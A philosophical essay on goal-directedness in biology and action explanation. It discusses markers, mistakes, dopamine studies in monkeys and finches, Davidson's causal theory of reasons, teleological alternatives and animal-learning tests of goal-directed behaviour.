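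Their main example comes from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which reviews earlier recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys and models the neurons' activity mathematically. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At the start of training, most of the dopamine neurons fired briefly just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

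Schultz and colleagues interpret the firing as an error in prediction. In their model, the error at any moment is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received at that moment, V is the amount of reward still expected, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and let the juice be worth 1. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error when the light comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. When it fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The neurons' bursts, silences and dips match these numbers.

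The light had no value for the monkey at first, and a tone or a touch could have replaced it. After training, the light met the definition of a marker because it was wholly distinct from the juice, systematically accompanied the juice in the laboratory, and helped the monkey get it. The association could weaken if the experimenter stopped giving juice after the light. The monkey's reaching alone shows that the light became a marker. The recordings add evidence about how the monkey learned.

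Schultz and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a rat learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food always follows. The rat's behaviour shows that it still expects food after the light but has learned nothing from the sound, presumably because the light already predicted the food. The sound nevertheless seems to satisfy all four clauses of the definition, since it systematically goes with food and the rat *could* use it. So a marker need not be something the animal currently responds to, although it is in nearly all of Hill and colleagues' examples.

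### A worm that changes its response

They also use learning to argue against field theory, Babcock and McShea's view that a larger structure around an organism directs it. The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lives on rotting food and eats bacteria. Some of the bacteria around it are nourishing, while others cause disease. According to Hill and colleagues, field theory implies that the nourishing bacteria direct the worm to approach and the harmful ones direct it to keep away.

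But the worm finds food by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food, so worms approach them and risk infection. In experiments published in 2025, Peedikayil-Kurien and colleagues showed that hermaphrodite worms at first attracted to the smell of harmful bacteria learned from experience to avoid it. Their response to the smell changed even though the bacteria had not. Hill and colleagues conclude that the marker, and how the worm responds to it, connects the worm's behaviour to the field.

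Babcock and McShea could answer that the smell is a field, since it spreads from the bacteria and surrounds the worm. They could also say that the change in response belongs to a second goal-directed system inside the worm, as they do for an organism that moves towards light at one stage of life and away from it at another. So the example doesn't refute field theory, but it does show that we can't tell from the field alone whether a worm will approach, or whether approaching would be a mistake. We also need to know what the worm has learned and what the bacteria would do to it.

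### Standards for something not yet in use

In the cases so far, the environment can reveal a mistake fairly soon, but a bird building a nest has to wait much longer. The nest must fit the eggs, keep them at the right temperature and be hard for predators to find, but the bird won't know whether it has succeeded until the chicks have left, when it is too late to alter the nest. Hill and colleagues say that the bird must therefore work to an internal standard of correctness, which determines what counts as a mistake and guides any corrections. The finished nest is an intermediate goal on the way to surviving chicks. Hill and colleagues extend the point to limbs, nerves and platelets, which the body must also assemble correctly before it can use them.

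They describe this as a conceptual point, not an empirical one, and admit that biologists still know little about how it works in nests. Male zebra finches bring most of the material, and the females modify what the males have done. Hill and his co-authors predict that the females use a standard for nest building to make these changes, but nobody has yet tested this. A nest can be too shallow even if the bird has no internal standard to compare it with, so the claim that the bird makes such a comparison needs separate evidence.

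### How a zebra finch judges its song

There is more evidence about song. According to *Dopamine for performance evaluation*, a young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, often his father, and spends the next couple of months learning to copy it by something like trial and error. He gets no food for a good attempt. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that such a learner must therefore build his own measure of success, presumably by comparing what he hears himself sing with a desired state.

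In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons take part in this. They sometimes played a distorting sound over part of a finch's song as he sang. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when an expected distortion didn't occur. The monkeys' neurons had shown a similar pattern, with juice in place of a well-sung syllable. But the finches might only have been learning when to expect an odd noise.

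Duffy, Latimer and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine neurons evaluate natural fluctuations in performance quality*, tested whether the neurons also respond to ordinary variation in a finch's singing by analysing the parts of the song that the experimenters had not distorted. They studied 22 neurons that had responded to the distortions and 23 that had not, in 19 adult males, with most neurons recorded over some 20 to 80 performances of the song. They described each moment of song by eight features, including pitch and loudness, and asked whether small differences in these features predicted how often a neuron fired. The neurons should have fired before the differences if they helped to produce the song, and after them if they helped to evaluate it.

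In the neurons that had responded to distortion, the link was strongest from 0 to 100 milliseconds after the difference in song, peaking at 3.74 standard deviations above the level in randomly shuffled data. The other neurons showed no such peak. Duffy and colleagues also looked at the shape of the relationships between song and firing. A curve fitted 43 per cent of them better than a straight line did, which was no more than expected by chance. In 78 per cent of these curved relationships, firing was highest for one version of the sound and lower on either side of it, as one would expect if the bird had a single best version. The straight-line relationships could mean that a bird was still trying to shift his song in some direction, for example to a higher pitch.

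The birds in this study were adults, and nobody compared their songs with their fathers'. The "best" version of a song was the one after which their dopamine neurons fired most, so the study gives no independent evidence of what standard the birds were using. Hill and colleagues incorrectly describe it as showing that, while young finches are learning, their dopamine neurons are more active the closer a song comes to the father's.

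A later experiment comes closer to what they need. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male finches from 61 to 100 days of age and measured dopamine in a part of the brain used for song. For each of 25 syllables, they measured how close each attempt came to the bird's own adult version, compared with his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Later attempts also tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

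The standard in this experiment was the bird's own future song, not his father's. But when a bird was adding a sound from his tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that contained the sound were accompanied by more dopamine than attempts that didn't, which suggests that the memory of the tutor matters. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, report more direct evidence from different neurons. They recorded from LMAN, a region of young finches' brains, and found some neurons that fired more when a syllable was closer to the tutor's and others that fired less.

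Together these studies support the claim that a finch evaluates his song by some internal standard, but they also complicate it. The dopamine signal that Kasdin and colleagues measured depended on how an attempt compared with recent ones, not just on how good it was. The same clumsy sound could therefore raise dopamine in a beginner, if it was better than his last few attempts, and lower it in a more practised bird. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reports that in adults dopamine also peaks near the start of each song phrase, so not all of it reflects how well the bird sang. Researchers would still have to raise or lower dopamine during particular syllables in young birds to show that it causes the learning.

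The researchers in the 2025 experiment separated the finches from the colony at about 47 days old, so the birds had no mate or rival to respond to them and no reward, but they still improved. Hill and colleagues think that practice of this kind may connect survival goals with human activities such as learning to dance or play a piece of music, which people often pursue for their own sake. They leave open whether such activities require conscious intentions.

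## Does the account by Hill and his co-authors stay independent of explanation?

Hill and colleagues set out to say what goal-directedness is without relying on anything that might explain it, and most of their account does this. However, their claim that a nest-building bird works to an internal standard does rely on a possible explanation. Their claims about markers avoid this only if we treat them as discoveries about goal-directed behaviour, not as part of its definition. The account also needs a standard for calling a response mistaken, and some of the theories that could supply one themselves explain why living things are as they are.

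### The word "directed"

A reader could object that the account is circular, because the words "directed" and "goal" appear in G0, G1 and G2 and in the definition of a marker. Suppose two biologists disagree about whether a tadpole's development is goal-directed. To fill in G2, they have to enter a goal. One writes "becoming a frog" and the other leaves the space blank, and nothing in G2 shows who is right.

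This circularity doesn't by itself make the account depend on an explanation. Defining "parent" by "child" and "child" by "parent" is circular, but it involves no claim about causes. The danger is that "directed" is ambiguous. Hill and his co-authors say they mean a pattern and not an inner goal, but G2 alone is compatible with either reading.

The best reply is that we can characterise a property accurately without reducing it to something else. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* discusses an approach that treats goals in this way, as ends that an organism tends to reach by drawing on a repertoire of responses, in surroundings that help or hinder it. These notions depend on one another, since surroundings can help or hinder only in relation to a goal. Fulda compares them with viscosity, a liquid's resistance to flow. Physicists relate viscosity to other properties of the liquid as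 a whole, such as density, and don't define it by any arrangement of molecules. Honey, water and milk are all viscous, though they contain different molecules.

The comparison helps only if something outside the circle connects the concepts to observation. An engineer can measure viscosity by timing a steel ball as it sinks through honey. Fulda describes a comparable test for goals, in which we change the circumstances, keep the goal the same, and see whether the behaviour adapts. If a gazelle jumps left, the cheetah chasing it turns left.

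Hill and colleagues could start from a description by the biologist C. H. Waddington, whose approach they want to build on. He wrote in 1957 that most activities of a living organism tend to produce a characteristic end result, a description that doesn't mention goals. A biologist could find such a result, enter it in G2 as a provisional goal, and then ask whether the activity can come too late, stop too soon or happen in the wrong place. A marble in a bowl also tends towards a characteristic result, but its movement can't come too late. The circularity is therefore harmless, provided that we can say what "too late" means without already knowing the goal.

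### Markers are causes

The GPO triplets on exposed collagen make platelets start a clot, and Hill and his co-authors call the marker the "causal agent". So a critic could say that their description already contains an explanation. A doctor asking why blood had clotted in a cut artery would learn something from hearing about the collagen.

But a description can mention what sets a process off and still leave open how the process works. A doorbell rings when someone presses the button. The press is a cause, but an electrician who knows only this can't tell whether a battery or a transformer powers the bell. Likewise, "toads approach things that move like worms" mentions a cause of the toad's approach and is compatible with many theories about its brain. To test an explanation fairly, we need a description that leaves out that explanation, though it can mention other causes.

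Hill and his co-authors also use markers to explain why mistakes and mimicry are possible. The earlier *Mistake-Making* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2022) argues that a "general explanatory framework" for biology is valuable and achievable, and starts from the potential of all biological systems to make mistakes. An account can consistently use markers to explain mistakes while leaving open what explains goal-directedness. It would lose its independence from explanation only if a marker had to start or stop anything that counts as goal-directed, because the definition would then include a cause.

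A bacterium swimming towards glucose is a useful test, since it detects the same substance it feeds on. A defender of the account can say that the glucose the bacterium has already met is a marker for the glucose ahead, which may have run out. But if such a small difference is enough, it is hard to imagine an organism that doesn't use markers. It would be better to treat the use of markers as a generalisation that biologists could refute, for example by finding an animal that no imitation of its food could fool.

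The claim that a nest-building bird must work to an internal standard is harder to defend. If something in the bird specifies the finished nest and guides the building, the bird has a goal as well as goal-directed behaviour. Hill and colleagues don't think this claim has to wait for experiments, yet they criticise philosophers for deciding in advance how birds build. A bird that pushed a stick into any gap it felt with its breast would repair a damaged nest without comparing it with any internal standard.

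Hill and his co-authors could reply that "internal" means only that the standard doesn't refer to what later happens to the chicks, and that nothing in the bird has to register it. That reply removes the inner goal, but a standard that nothing in the bird registers can't guide the bird's repairs. Experimenters would have to find out whether the bird registers the standard, as they have begun to do with the zebra finch's song.

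### Where does the standard come from?

To say that a clot formed too late, we need a standard for when it should have formed. If that standard comes from a theory of why animals' blood clots at all, the description is no longer independent of explanation.

*Biological mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2026), by the same six authors, gives the fullest definition of a mistake. On this definition, an action is a mistake if it threatens the correct function of the system that performs it, of one of that system's parts or members, or of a larger whole that the system belongs to. An action threatens a function if it leads to something inconsistent with that function, or would do so if nothing intervened. A system functions correctly when it acts effectively in its environment, which means at least surviving, staying healthy and intact, and reproducing.

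For example, a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball is making a mistake, even though she is healthy and hens can't tell golf balls from eggs. The dinosaurs killed by a meteorite made no mistake, because nothing they did caused their deaths. Oderberg and colleagues call this a mere failure. They also say that an error in copying DNA is neutral in itself, and that whether it is a mistake depends on its consequences for the organism. So an enzyme could make the same copying error twice, and only one of the two would be a mistake.

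The idea of effective action relies on little explanatory theory. A farmer doesn't need to know how hens evolved to see that golf balls don't hatch. But Oderberg and colleagues say that they don't aim to address the foundational question of standards of correctness, and they leave open whether the relevant environment is the one an organism is in, the one in which it evolved, or any to which it can adapt. The choice matters for newly hatched sea turtles, which crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is the sea, but on a beach with hotels they may crawl inland and die. Their response is a mistake on the beach with hotels, but it would have been correct on the beaches where their ancestors hatched.

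Self-sacrifice is also awkward for the definition. A worker honeybee that stings a bear protects the colony but usually dies, and under the definition an action that threatens *either* the bee or the colony is a mistake. Oderberg and colleagues could say that defending the colony is part of a worker's correct function, even when it kills her. That seems right, but it doesn't follow from the bee's own survival, health or reproduction, so they would need another reason for saying it.

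Natural selection could supply a standard of correctness. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defended the selected-effects theory of function, which holds that a trait is supposed to do what selection favoured it for. Colonies whose workers stung intruders left more descendants, so a sting can be correct even if it kills the bee. But this theory explains why bees have stings, and if we used it to say what goal-directedness is, we would be defining a pattern by its evolutionary cause, as Mayr did with his evolved programs. People can also recognise that something has gone wrong without the theory. Rudolf Virchow worked out in the 1840s that clots from the veins could travel to the lungs and block arteries there, over a decade before Darwin published his theory. Oderberg and colleagues neither reject the selected-effects theory nor rely on it.

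Barandiaran and Rama derive the standard from how an organism works now. A living body falls apart unless its own activity keeps renewing it, and each part relies on the others for this. The liver and lungs can keep working only if the heart pumps blood at a suitable rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly is failing by a standard that comes from what the rest of the body needs. They extend the idea to behaviour. An animal's habits form a network that maintains itself through use, and the habits depend on one another. For example, a person reaching for a fridge handle relies on a leg to hold their weight.

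This avoids evolutionary history but brings in a theory of how organisms keep themselves going. Fulda raises a further objection to views of this kind. An animal may fail to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, without dying. If the standard is whatever the animal needs to exist, it is unclear how a living animal could fall short of it. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that goals are nested. If one means to a goal fails, the animal can try another, and if they all fail, it can switch to a different goal that serves the same higher purpose. An error can thus disrupt one part and leave the rest intact.

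Their main example is a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and a baby aged 8 to 12 months finds it there at least three times. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B in full view of the baby. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. The psychologist Jean Piaget explained the mistake by how babies represent objects. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explained it by the dynamics of looking, reaching and remembering a movement. Babies do significantly better if they can stand up for the search at B, which suggests that posture matters. Barandiaran and Rama interpret the mistake as poor coordination between the baby's movements and the goal of finding the toy.

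The example supports Hill and his co-authors in one way. All these researchers agree that the baby reaches for the wrong place, though they disagree about why, so we can identify a mistake before we explain it. But reaching for A is wrong because the baby is trying to get the toy, which is at B, and not because the baby's survival is at stake. In this case we have to know the goal to see the mistake, so we can't use the mistake to discover whether there is a goal.

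Hill and colleagues avoid this problem by concentrating on survival goals, where reaching the goal usually benefits the animal. Reaching other goals can harm it, as when a rat accurately, promptly and successfully presses a lever for cocaine. For survival goals, effective action is the best of the three standards because it assumes least about causes, but anyone who uses it has to specify the environment and whose benefit counts. It doesn't remove the circularity in the case of the baby's toy.

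### When the immune system attacks the body

Autoimmune disease is a test of whether a standard for goal-directedness can separate the goal of a process from its usual effect. In rheumatoid arthritis, for example, the immune system attacks the lining of the joints by several means, including antibodies and cells, and the attack often returns when treatment stops. By Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence, this attack looks as goal-directed as one on an infection. Matthen and Levy object that Nagel would have to call the destruction of the body the goal. Their objection seems to rest on the unstated premise that, on Nagel's account, the goal of a process is whatever outcome its goal-directed mechanisms drive it towards. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected.

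A critic could answer that destroying infections was never the goal, and that the immune system simply destroys whatever carries certain molecules, which it does without error in the joints. The mechanism is the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell which is right by examining it. Hill and his co-authors can prefer "destroying infectious agents" only because it helps the animal, so the standard of correctness also determines what the goal is.

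The reply succeeds on any of the three standards. The attack cripples the patient, natural selection did not preserve immune systems for destroying healthy joints, and joints are part of the body that has to maintain itself. Other cases are harder. Immune cells also kill the body's own cells when these become cancerous, which is not a mistake, so their goal can't simply be to destroy what is foreign. The standards may differ when immune cells attack a transplanted kidney that is keeping someone alive. This is a mistake by the standard of effective action, but less clearly one by the standard of selection history, because our ancestors had no transplants and attacking foreign tissue may have been part of how their immune systems fought infection.

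Calling the attack "misdirected" therefore describes both what the immune system tends to do and what would be good for the animal, though none of this posits an inner goal in the system.

### Do people see purpose where there is none?

Okasha doubts there is a single phenomenon for such an account to describe. Writers on goal-directedness have applied the term to the early divisions of an embryo, the repair of tissue, foraging, writing an article and the running of an engine. Biologists have no common term for all of these, and they use "function" constantly but "goal-directed" rarely. Okasha concedes that this doesn't prove much, since a biologist can attribute a goal without using the word. But he suggests these processes may have nothing in common except their effect on us, in which case we project goal-directedness onto nature rather than discover it there.

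Okasha cites research which suggests that people tend from an early age to see intention and purpose where there is none. In a classic 1944 experiment on adults, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, doing things like chasing and fighting one another. They presumably knew that triangles aren't alive, so they may only have been choosing the easiest way to describe the movements.

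In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues tested whether scientific training removes the tendency. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena, some of which falsely attributed a purpose to nature, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had only about three seconds to answer accepted more of these false explanations than scientists who could take their time, although they still did well on control questions. The scientists accepted fewer than students did, but about as many as humanities scholars.

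So the impression that a process has a purpose is weak evidence that it has one, even when the impression is a scientist's. The experiments give us a reason to want other evidence, but they don't show that a salmon's swimming only looks goal-directed, because people who sometimes see purpose where there is none can also see it where it exists.

Liability to mistakes may not be enough to make the account independent of explanation. Whether a clot kills someone doesn't depend on how an observer sees it, but harm isn't the same as a mistake. The meteorite harmed the dinosaurs without their making one. For Oderberg and colleagues, a mistake is something the organism *does*, so they need to say what an agent is. In the simplest case, their definition counts one thing as acting on another if it changes the other without itself changing intrinsically. They accept that water is therefore an agent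 when it dissolves salt. They distinguish biological agents by a set of features that the definition presupposes, including liability to mistakes. This won't persuade anyone who suspects that people project mistakes onto platelets, since someone who sees a triangle as chasing a disc can presumably also see it as failing to catch the disc.

Oderberg and colleagues have a better answer to the charge that talk of mistakes is only metaphor. They ask the critic for an account that explains the cases better, and say that if the idea of mistakes led to fruitful experiments, this would indirectly support the reality of mistakes. That is a fair test, but it makes the case for real mistakes depend on what they help to explain, even if the description of mistakes is itself free of explanation.

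Liability to mistakes may not be enough to answer the complaint about variety. Fulda uses viscosity to show that different mechanisms don't rule out a common property. Cheetahs, amoebae and white blood cells pursue things by different means, just as honey and water flow by the movement of different molecules. But physicists can use the same equations to help predict how both liquids flow. If all we know about clotting and nest building is that both can go wrong, studying one tells us little about the other, and "can make mistakes" would only be a new name for the resemblance that Okasha noticed.

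Markers also support predictions. If flies and platelets respond to markers, we can expect the right imitation to fool many other organisms, and we can look for one. Oderberg and colleagues give examples at very different scales. Some plants confuse bacteria by mimicking signals the bacteria use to infect them. The bacterium that causes meningitis looks enough like a human cell to escape part of the immune system. Some molecules bind to an enzyme in place of the molecule it should act on. Something similar happened when the biologist J. F. Gudernatsch fed thyroid gland to tadpoles in 1912, and they turned into tiny frogs far too early.

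Reliance on markers might rival Okasha's inner representation as the common feature that would make goal-directed processes a natural kind, since a platelet can respond to a marker without representing a clot. But it is a causal property, so defining goal-directedness by it would make the account depend on mechanism. The definition would also include machines. A lighted match held near a thermostat turns off the heating in a cold room, much as a flower that looks like a wounded insect attracts a fly. Oderberg and colleagues say that a device can make mistakes only in relation to the living things that built it or use it. This excludes the thermostat as an agent in its own right, but only because of whose purposes it serves, not because of any difference in how the match and the flower work.

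## What does an explanation by beliefs and desires add, and how is it tested?

A woman who turns her thermostat down to 17 degrees may tell us that she wants to save money. She has named a desire, and she expects us to fill in the belief that a cooler house costs less to heat. Davidson argued in 1963 that whenever we give someone's reason for an action, we point to a favourable attitude towards actions of some sort and a belief that this action is of that sort. The attitude need not be sensible. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

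A belief and a desire explain an action under some descriptions and not others. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Causation, however, holds between events no matter how we describe them. If flipping the switch blew a fuse, then so did alerting the prowler, because they were the same event. So an intentional explanation adds what appealed to the agent about the action, which a record of the action and its effects leaves out.

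### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose that a man exercises, that he wants to lose weight, and that he believes exercise will help. All of this could be true of someone who exercises only because a friend asked him to come along. Davidson's argument starts from this possibility:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So when a reason does explain an action, something more must be true than that the person had the reason and did what it favoured.
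3. The only promising account of this extra element is that the reason caused the action.
4. So, until someone offers a better account, we should accept that reasons explain actions by causing them.

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, illustrates the first two steps with Amelie, who has reason to visit both Carol and Steve in Chicago but goes only to see Carol. We could not learn this from either a list of her desires or a description of her journey.

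Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn, and we understand the movement once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but replied that a redescription can mention a cause, as when we call an injury a burn. He also argued that fitting an action into a pattern doesn't show whether the person acted for that reason. The driver may know that he ought to signal, know how to do it and raise his arm at the right moment, but raise it to wave to a friend.

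Another objection was that causes require laws, and no law predicts what people will do when they want something. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover each case, but it might be about neurons rather than reasons. He therefore posits a state of the agent but says very little about what that state is like inside.

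Critics also said that a desire isn't distinct enough from the action to cause it. If wanting to turn on the light just means being disposed to do whatever would turn it on, the desire explains the action about as well as "it was soluble" explains why sugar dissolved. Davidson answered that solubility is defined by a single test, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and in other actions. By the same reasoning, "the bird wants a nest" means more than "the bird tends to build one" only if the want also shows itself in something besides nest-building.

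### When the right desire works in the wrong way

Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused him to do so, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

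A causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We might exclude this case by requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. That doesn't exclude the climber's case, because the chain goes wrong between his desire and his hands, before he begins to carry out any plan. Davidson concluded that desires must cause actions "in the right way", and he despaired of saying what the right way was. Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* and thinks Davidson's refusal to specify it contains a valuable insight.

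Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason has to cause an action in order to explain it. The climber example doesn't refute this, because it shows only that causing the action isn't enough. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to define goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that a desire causes, since the climber's slackening grip would then count as goal-directed.

We can usually tell the two kinds of letting go apart by considering what the climber would have done in different circumstances. If the rope had snagged, a climber who meant to drop his companion would have shaken it free, but one whose hands had gone weak would not. This test uses persistence, a feature of behaviour, to decide which causal route the desire took. It suggests that people who define goal-directedness by an inner cause still need the pattern in behaviour to pick out the cause they mean, though it doesn't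 establish what the right route is.

### Explaining by the goal alone

Charles Taylor proposed in 1964 that we can explain behaviour by its goal, without mentioning a desire. Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* restates the idea for animals. If an outcome is an animal's goal, the animal reliably does whatever would soon bring that outcome about, given its build and situation, provided that it is able to. An animal whose goal is to eat will kill when killing would get it food, and climb when climbing would. So we can say that it climbed because climbing would get it food. Taylor did not claim to know that human behaviour works like this. He thought the evidence was still insufficient to decide between this kind of explanation and a mechanistic one.

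Wright's version of Taylor's proposal follows his own formula for explanation by ends. It says that an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if the behaviour occurs *because* it tends to produce that outcome. Past learning, planning or natural selection could make this true, so Wright didn't deny that goal-directed behaviour has causes, though he declined to name one inside the animal.

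Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, goes much further and holds that explanations of behaviour by its purpose are not causal at all. On this view, saying that Amelie travels in order to see Carol fully answers Davidson's question about which reason she acted on. George Wilson gave the same answer in 1989. Carl Ginet answered instead that the intention accompanying Amelie's journey settles which reason she acted on, whether or not it causes the journey. Capraru accepts that such replies can meet Davidson's challenge, but asks why people so often do what they have reason to do if reasons don't cause actions.

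Wilson treated something close to this as a fundamental fact about agency: people wouldn't even try to do something unless they thought it might serve one of their objectives. It is strange to treat this as fundamental, because we can change what people do by changing what they believe. If Carol rings to say that she has moved to Boston, Amelie cancels her trip to Chicago. We normally accept that sort of change as evidence of a cause. Such evidence is less of a problem for Wright, who can say that the connection between behaviour and result depends on whatever Carol's call altered.

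Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate, since one side can't say in causal terms what makes a chain deviant and the other has difficulty with counterfactual situations. Sehon treats deviance as a reason to give up on causes. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, he argues that every proposed solution fails. But the causal claim can be true even if a definition is out of reach. Jokes cause laughter, for example, even though nobody has a precise definition of how a joke must cause laughter for someone to be laughing *at* the joke.

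The three views also differ about what a goal is. For Davidson, an explanation by a goal posits a desire, and we can be wrong about whether the desire exists or whether it caused the action. He thought we can be wrong even about our own desires. Someone who poisons Charles may sincerely say that he wanted to spare Charles pain when he really wanted Charles out of the way. For Taylor and Wright, the goal is simply an outcome, and they posit a connection between the behaviour and its tendency to bring that outcome about. Sehon doesn't posit an inner state either, but he thinks the fact that an action has a purpose can't be reduced to causes.

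We often want more than Taylor's formula to explain behaviour. *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* compares a lion with an iron bar, which rusts whenever there is water vapour about. The lion responds to buffalo far less reliably. She ignores them when she isn't hungry, and if she hasn't noticed a buffalo upwind, she doesn't crouch, although crouching would help her to eat. Her desire explains why she hunts on some days and not on others, and her perception explains why she misses chances and makes mistakes. A healthy heart, by contrast, pumps blood all the time, so we can explain it by what it is for without attributing desires to it. The essay maintains that anything with desires must act for goals, but that animals can act for goals without having desires.

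### An outcome and a state of the agent

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "goal", which can refer to an outcome or to a state of the agent. When a bird is building a nest, the outcome is the finished nest, and the state is the bird's desire for a nest, if it has such a desire.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, use "goal" to mean the outcome an action is directed at. Their subject is what people do together, such as walking to a station, but they first need to explain what makes any action directed at an outcome. They propose that some "state, structure or situation" coordinates the agent's actions in a way that would normally help the outcome to occur. The coordination could come from an intention, a habit, a biological function or a combination of these. They call the account mechanistically neutral because it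 doesn't specify which. They don't deny that intentions cause intentional actions, but they treat that as a separate question.

Leafcutter ants chew up leaves, mix them with droppings and feed the mixture to a fungus, which they also protect from parasites. Biologists could establish that these actions are directed at growing the fungus while knowing little about what in the ants causes this. Like Hill and colleagues, Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't assume that the ant therefore has a goal of her own.

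Their account leaves open what the cause is but still requires one, because anything that coordinates actions affects them. This helps with the climber, whose desire upset his actions instead of coordinating them. The word "normally" raises a question that Hill and colleagues also face about which circumstances set the standard.

Davidson and Taylor seem to contradict each other less directly once we separate outcomes from inner states. Taylor explains behaviour by the outcome it tracks, while Davidson explains it by a state of the agent that specifies the outcome and moves the agent. Both explanations are probably true of Amelie, but Taylor's could be true of an ant even if Davidson's were false.

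### Do children begin with goals?

If an explanation by an outcome is simpler than one by beliefs and desires, children might learn to give it first. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-old babies an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the barrier was gone, the babies looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight path, as if the jump surprised them. Babies who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference. The babies seem to have expected the circle to take a sensible route to an outcome, which doesn't require any idea of what the circle wants or thinks.

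The evidence about older children comes mostly from the false-belief task. A girl puts a toy in one box and leaves the room, and someone moves it to another box while she is away. Peters, in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*, reports that three-year-olds consistently say that she will look in the box where the toy is now. By about four, most children say that she will look where she left it. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have an attractive explanation of the younger children's mistake. They propose that the children predict where the girl *should* look to find the toy, using the facts and what it would be good for her to achieve, without considering her beliefs.

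Children under four may have some grasp of false beliefs. Peters notes that studies tracking where children look, rather than asking them questions, have found some sensitivity to false beliefs at seven months. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing results of this kind, so it is still unclear which of the two abilities develops first.

Perner and others also claim that adults still explain actions mainly by facts and goals. For example, we say that a baker gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven, and we don't normally add that he believes this. Peters disagrees and cites studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who collected more than 6,000 explanations from over 700 people. On average, 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own behaviour cited a reason, as did 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's behaviour. The rest mostly cited background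 causes, such as "he's lazy".

These figures count against the claim about adults only if citing a reason means ascribing a mental state, and most of the reasons in Malle's data did not mention one. Typical examples had the form "Jane called her husband because she was late", without "she thought". Peters argues that such speakers tacitly ascribe the belief, because it would sound absurd to add "but she didn't believe she was late". The absurdity shows that the explanation can't be right unless Jane had the belief, but not that the speaker was thinking about her belief. It is just as odd to say "the plate broke because it fell, but it wasn't breakable", yet people who explain broken plates aren't usually thinking about dispositions.

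### A rat's reason for pressing a lever

What people say about actions can't settle what produces them, so psychologists have looked for tests that don't depend on anybody's explanation. In research on animal learning, "goal-directed" names a kind of cause. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson set two criteria, which Okasha reports:

- The goal criterion: the action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal.
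- The instrumental criterion: the action must be sensitive to the causal relation between the action and its outcome.

Dickinson calls behaviour that fails these criteria "habitual". The criteria correspond closely to Davidson's pair, since one tests for something like a desire and the other for something like a belief.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the goal criterion by making a food unattractive. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, while a second kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then took the lever away and made one group of rats ill after eating the earned pellets and another group ill after eating the free ones, until each group refused the pellets that had preceded its illness. They then put the lever back but gave no food. The rats that had come to refuse the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to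 refuse the free ones.

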